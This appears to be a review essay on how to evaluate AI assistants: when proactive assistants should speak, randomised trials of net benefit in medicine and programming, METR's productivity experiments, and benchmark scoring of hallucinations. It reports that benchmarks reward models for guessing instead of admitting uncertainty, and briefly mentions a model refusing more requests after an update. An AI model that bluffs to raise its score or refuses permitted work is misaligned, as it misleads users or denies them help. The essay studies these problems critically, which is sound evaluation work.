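A proactive assistant that listens to a conversation has to decide at every pause whether to speak. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) tested this decision on 28,058 pauses, only 12% of which called for a hint. An assistant that never spoke would be right at about 88% of those pauses, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance. A benchmark has to count misses and false alarms separately, and also check whether the assistant's hints are helpful.

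One assistant offers hints of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. In the usual design, a small model decides whether to speak and a second model writes the hint. With this design, the assistant spoke at 84% of the pauses that called for a hint and at only 3.5% of those that didn't. Even so, 23.5% of its 3,682 hints were false alarms.

Talukder and Haque also scored timing and content together, counting a hint as correct only if it came at the right moment and exactly matched the expected words. By this measure, 24% of the two-model assistant's hints were correct. The measure undercounts useful hints, because a differently worded hint can be just as useful. If only the exact matches helped, each would have to help the user more than about three other hints distracted her for the assistant to be worth using.

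The researchers then built a single model that decides partway through its calculations whether to give a hint, and writes one only if it decides to. In the better of two versions, about 20% of hints were false alarms, and 28% had both the right timing and the right words. This version also ran faster than the two-model design. The gain in timing is uncertain, because in repeated training runs that stopped earlier, it was on average no better than the two-model design at deciding when to give a hint.

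Making either system more cautious would reduce false alarms but suppress some good hints. Limiting the two-model assistant to speaking at 1% of the pauses that called for silence raised the share of its hints that were fully correct from 24% to 30%, but lowered the share of needed hints that it delivered correctly from 26% to 21%. Which setting is better depends on how much an interruption bothers the user, which the benchmark does not measure.

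The test also differs greatly from real conversation, because a language model wrote the dialogues and decided which pauses called for a hint. People rated the hints, but one person supplied 829 of the 1,144 ratings. Raters saw hints only at moments that called for one, so they could not judge the timing. On recordings of real meetings, a model trained to decide when to speak did about as well as a simple method that used only basic information about the conversation.

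### When people in a chat want to hear from an AI

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the people in a conversation when they would have wanted help. Their benchmark, PITCH, uses 35 typed conversations in which groups of two to four people planned a trip or discussed research. Afterwards, the 89 participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could have contributed, such as the price of a hotel. Group members then marked the best moment for each message and the range of moments they would have accepted, or said it should not appear at all.

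The researchers gave the same messages to 15 AI models. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. In another test, it could read the whole conversation before choosing. People who had not taken part in the conversations also took the live test.

| Who chose the moment | Someone's ideal moment | Acceptable to at least one person | Too early for everyone |
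|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| AI models, reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | – |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | – |

In hindsight, the models could identify a good moment to speak, but in the live test they usually spoke too soon. Only 1% of their messages came too late for everyone. Showing them the next five turns raised the share of ideal moments to only 22.4%. The average model did worse than the human outsiders, but the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, found an ideal moment 32.8% of the time.

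Wang and colleagues examined the available reasons the models gave for speaking. In 93% of cases the only reason was that the message was relevant, and in 0.14% the explanation explicitly mentioned the option of waiting. A hotel price is relevant as soon as someone mentions a trip, but it is more useful once the group has chosen a city.

PITCH is a much better test of when an assistant should speak than of whether it should. Participants wrote the messages because they thought the information would help, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were against showing a message. A real assistant would also generate many messages that nobody wants. After the conversation had ended, participants chose the best moments for the messages, so the benchmark does not show whether speaking at those moments would have improved the trip or discussion.

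### Predicting what happens if the assistant does nothing

Some assistants predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for shops. From a few video frames of a customer, the assistant estimates what she wants, then predicts and compares what would happen if it greeted her, asked a question, gave information, recommended a product or held back. For example, holding back might let her keep comparing two products in peace but leave her unsure how they differ.

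The system chose the preferred action in 63.7% of 509 test cases. Without any predictions, it did so in 45.4%. Removing only the prediction for holding back lowered accuracy to 47.9%, although the system could still choose that option. Predicting the likely result of holding back therefore seems to matter. But accuracy may also have fallen because the system could no longer compare all five options in the same way.

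Two old general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on the same test, scoring 69.0% and 69.7%. Predicting each outcome therefore improved this small system but did not make it the best available. The researchers do not report how often it interrupted customers it should have left alone. A wrong answer could mean bothering someone who wanted to browse, ignoring someone who needed help, or choosing the wrong kind of help, and these mistakes do different amounts of harm.

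The test cases were synthetic, and the correct answers came from sales principles, language models and expert review. No customers reacted to the system's choices. Even a perfect score would show only that the system met the benchmark's standard for good service, which might suit the shop better than the customer.

### Tests with real users

Developers also train assistants on simulated users, because they are cheap and can be interrupted without limit. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on interactions with 1,000 people simulated by language models, covering when they wanted help and how much freedom the assistant should have to act. The assistant then adapted to each user's feedback. In a study with 34 real people, participants preferred it more often than the alternatives and reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted. These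 ratings are better evidence for its choices than simulated approval would be, but they do not show that it saved anyone time.

Users can also set the conditions for suggestions themselves. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people created AI writing partners and used them for a week. Each partner had a trigger, such as a pause in typing, and a condition, such as a claim that lacked evidence, and it offered a suggestion only when both applied. A pause alone is a weak cue, because the writer may be stuck or thinking productively. Participants still often ignored the suggestions to avoid losing their flow.

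An assistant that doesn't interrupt can still add mental work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, which shows suggestions in a side panel while the user waits for an AI agent to finish a task. It never opens a pop-up, and the user can ignore it. In a 16-person experiment, participants spent less time switching to other activities with Sidecar and felt they made more progress. But they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions for several steps ahead took the most effort.

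## How to measure the net effect of an assistant

Developers often test a proactive assistant by scoring its choices or asking people whether they like it. Neither method measures the net effect, because scoring the choices doesn't show what users do with the help, and users' opinions don't show how well they would have done without it. A model can do very well on a task on its own and still not help people who use it for the same task.

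### Medical advice from chatbots

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. They had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

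The models did much better alone than when people used them. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports that the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group. Briefly's *AI chatbots don't improve medical advice, study finds* quotes the paper as finding that chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying conditions, which would make the net effect on that measure negative.

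Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small changes in wording could produce very different advice, and people struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. A test that gives the model all the facts and grades its answer misses these problems.

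The trial's models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), points out that people may describe their own symptoms differently from made-up ones. The control group could search the internet, so the trial compares chatbots with people's usual methods, not with no help at all. That comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot.

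### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

In programming, better models helped people more, but only up to a point. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Each person worked either without AI or with one of seven models, which suggested code in the editor or answered questions in a chat window. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

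| Model | Change in time per task | Code suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b (weakest) | +10 s | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 s | – |

The crossover point may therefore lie between the two CodeLlama models, although only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant.

Large gains on benchmarks did not bring equally large gains in speed. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. The break-even formula predicts this kind of limit.

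Acceptance rates were a poor guide to speed. People accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b, though that difference could be chance. They also rated CodeLlama-34b less helpful, yet they worked faster with it. Its accepted suggestions were more likely to remain in the code a minute later, so measuring how much accepted code remained would have been more informative.

The average times cover only the tasks people finished, so the average for people with AI would fall if they gave up on more of the hard tasks, even if no one worked faster. But the number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between any of the groups. AI cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% but added 11.4% to the time for algorithm problems, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different average.

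### Choosing a fair comparison

In a sound trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to one of two conditions, with the assistant or without it. If each person does some tasks with help and some without, differences in skill between people matter less, so the trial needs fewer participants. But people may learn a method from the assistant and use it on their unaided tasks, which hides part of the benefit. Assigning each person to one condition for the whole trial avoids this problem.

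For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI help. One difficulty was defining "unaided", since programmers without Copilot still have older code-completion tools. Researchers should therefore report exactly which tools the comparison group had.

People in the unaided group can also open a chatbot themselves. Researchers can lend them restricted laptops, block websites, or ask them afterwards whether they broke the rules and promise not to penalise them for admitting it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) compared workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 of their submissions to online studies. Workers had used AI in only 1% of submissions, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted ones. Cheating at this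 rate would barely change most results, though a small trial could by chance recruit too many of the heavy users.

The assistant may also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. A trial that runs for months should use a fixed version, or at least record when each update arrived.

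Participants will nearly always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. Graders don't need to know which group produced the work, and they should apply the same standard to both. Researchers should decide in advance how many minutes an error is equivalent to. Otherwise they can wait for the results and emphasize either time or quality, whichever looks better.

A company can often run such a trial cheaply. If it can't give everyone a new assistant at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with the people still waiting.

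### When acceptance and self-reports mislead

Suppose a company tests an assistant that drafts replies to customer complaints. Staff send 70% of the drafts after light editing, and they estimate that each reply takes them 12 minutes instead of 20. By either measure the trial is a success. The company then records the average time that everyone spends on each reply:

| Minutes per reply | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
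|---|---|---|
| Asking for a draft and waiting | 0 | 2 |
| Reading and checking the draft | 0 | 5 |
| Writing or editing | 20 | 9 |
| **Writer's total** | **20** | **16** |
| Review by a supervisor | 4 | 8 |
| Putting right errors that customers report | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** | **28** |

The writers save time, but only half as much as they think. The supervisor spends longer on each reply because fluent drafts can contain wrong promises or prices. The share of replies that reach customers with an error rises from 5% to 10%, and each error takes 40 minutes to fix. On 1,000 replies a month, the writers save 67 hours, but other people spend an extra 100.

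Something similar may happen in software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared about 700 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers submitted 23% more pull requests, but reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The study does not show that these firms were worse off, but counting pull requests would have greatly overstated their gain.

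Some harms appear only when people next work alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved performance on arithmetic and reading tasks while people had it. Once they lost it, after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials don't show how long the effect lasts. A study of an assistant for students or trainees should end with an unaided test, ideally repeated some weeks later.

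### Varying accuracy to find the crossover point

A trial of one assistant shows whether that assistant helps, but not how accurate it must be for people to do at least as well with it as without it. Researchers can find that threshold by giving different groups versions of the assistant that differ in accuracy. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, show that people will work normally with an assistant whose advice the researchers control. The researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options an AI agent would favour at several points in a data analysis. The 50 experts followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, but only 15% of the experts mentioned the agent at all when asked to justify their choices.

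Suppose one group takes 50 minutes to do a task unaided. Three other groups take 58, 52 and 46 minutes with assistants that are right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Each extra 20 percentage points of accuracy saves six minutes, so a straight line through the three results puts the crossover point for time, where assisted work also takes 50 minutes, at about 67% accuracy.

The estimate is sensitive to the unaided average. If that average is wrong by three minutes, the crossover moves by ten points. If each 20 points of accuracy saved only two minutes, the same mistake would move it by 30. The unaided group should therefore be larger than the others. Rein and colleagues' interval for warning systems is very wide because the relationship between accuracy and benefit is weak.

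The errors must also resemble the assistant's real ones, as they did in Gaur's transcription experiment. Each participant should see only one level of accuracy and have enough practice to learn how much to trust the assistant. When mistakes could hurt someone, researchers should use past cases, because they can't ethically give doctors deliberately worsened advice about current patients.

A single crossover point may still hide large differences. If the trial includes both beginners and experts, or both short and long tasks, researchers should plan to estimate a separate point for each and recruit enough people to do so.

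### When people refuse to work without AI

An unaided group becomes harder to recruit once people depend on the assistant. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down while they believed it had sped them up. METR began a second experiment with newer tools that August. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust that experiment's results.

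Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks they chose themselves, and random assignment again determined when they could use AI.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results suggest that AI now saves time, though either could be due to chance. But a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased refusals.

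Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding a single task like that can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a ninth that takes two hours with it and 20 without. If she submits only the first eight, the experiment shows no effect. AI would cut her total time on all nine from 36 hours to 18.

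METR concluded that the missing developers and tasks were probably the ones with the most to gain, so the estimates likely understated the time saved. An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on the tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. The size of the missing benefit remains unknown, because developers' expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

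Other problems affected the tasks developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low. Developers also did other work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. The reported time with AI would be too high if they counted all the waiting, and too low if they left out the time they spent supervising the agent.

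METR considered six alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, surveys, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR also proposed giving everyone the same task and tried a version of this in November.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

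When the task is fixed, participants can't withhold the work that AI would help with most. Giving everyone an assistant also removes the main reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot had no unaided group, so it measured the advantage of one model over another, not the net effect of either. If the slower assistant doubled the time a job took, an assistant 1.8 times faster would still leave people slower than working alone. That is unlikely with these models, but the pilot cannot rule it out. Researchers could add a small, well-paid unaided group as a baseline.

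### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks don't measure an assistant's net effect, but they can change it, because developers train models to do well on them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because most benchmarks reward it. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so answering raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

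Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gives its users 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns

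*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and the guessing model's score falls from 64 to 28. With a threshold of 75%, it loses three, and the score falls to −44. The model that declined keeps its 60 points either way.

This is Horvitz's rule for acting or staying silent, with one point as the benefit of a right answer and the penalty as the harm from a wrong one. But a benchmark must use the same penalty for everyone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the task and the user. They want the new scoring in the main benchmarks, because developers could ignore a separate test of hallucination (false statements that sound plausible) if guessing still raised their models' scores elsewhere.

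### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers. It reports a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

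Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A high rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. The table compares the model that has the best accuracy with the one that has the best net score. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

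| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. It is the better model for a user if a wrong answer does her less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true if she can check a fact in a few seconds. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.1's score falls to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45.

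A low rate doesn't make a model useful either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero without helping anyone. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's rankings, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company soon changed. Counting false answers as a share of everything a model writes usually gives a much lower rate than counting them as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also tests what models know, but many people use assistants that can search the web.

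The benchmark doesn't involve users, so it cannot show how many wrong answers people would notice or what would happen if they believed the rest. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of the same model, one that guesses when unsure and one that declines to answer. The researchers would count the false answers people acted on and measure the time they spent looking elsewhere when the model declined.
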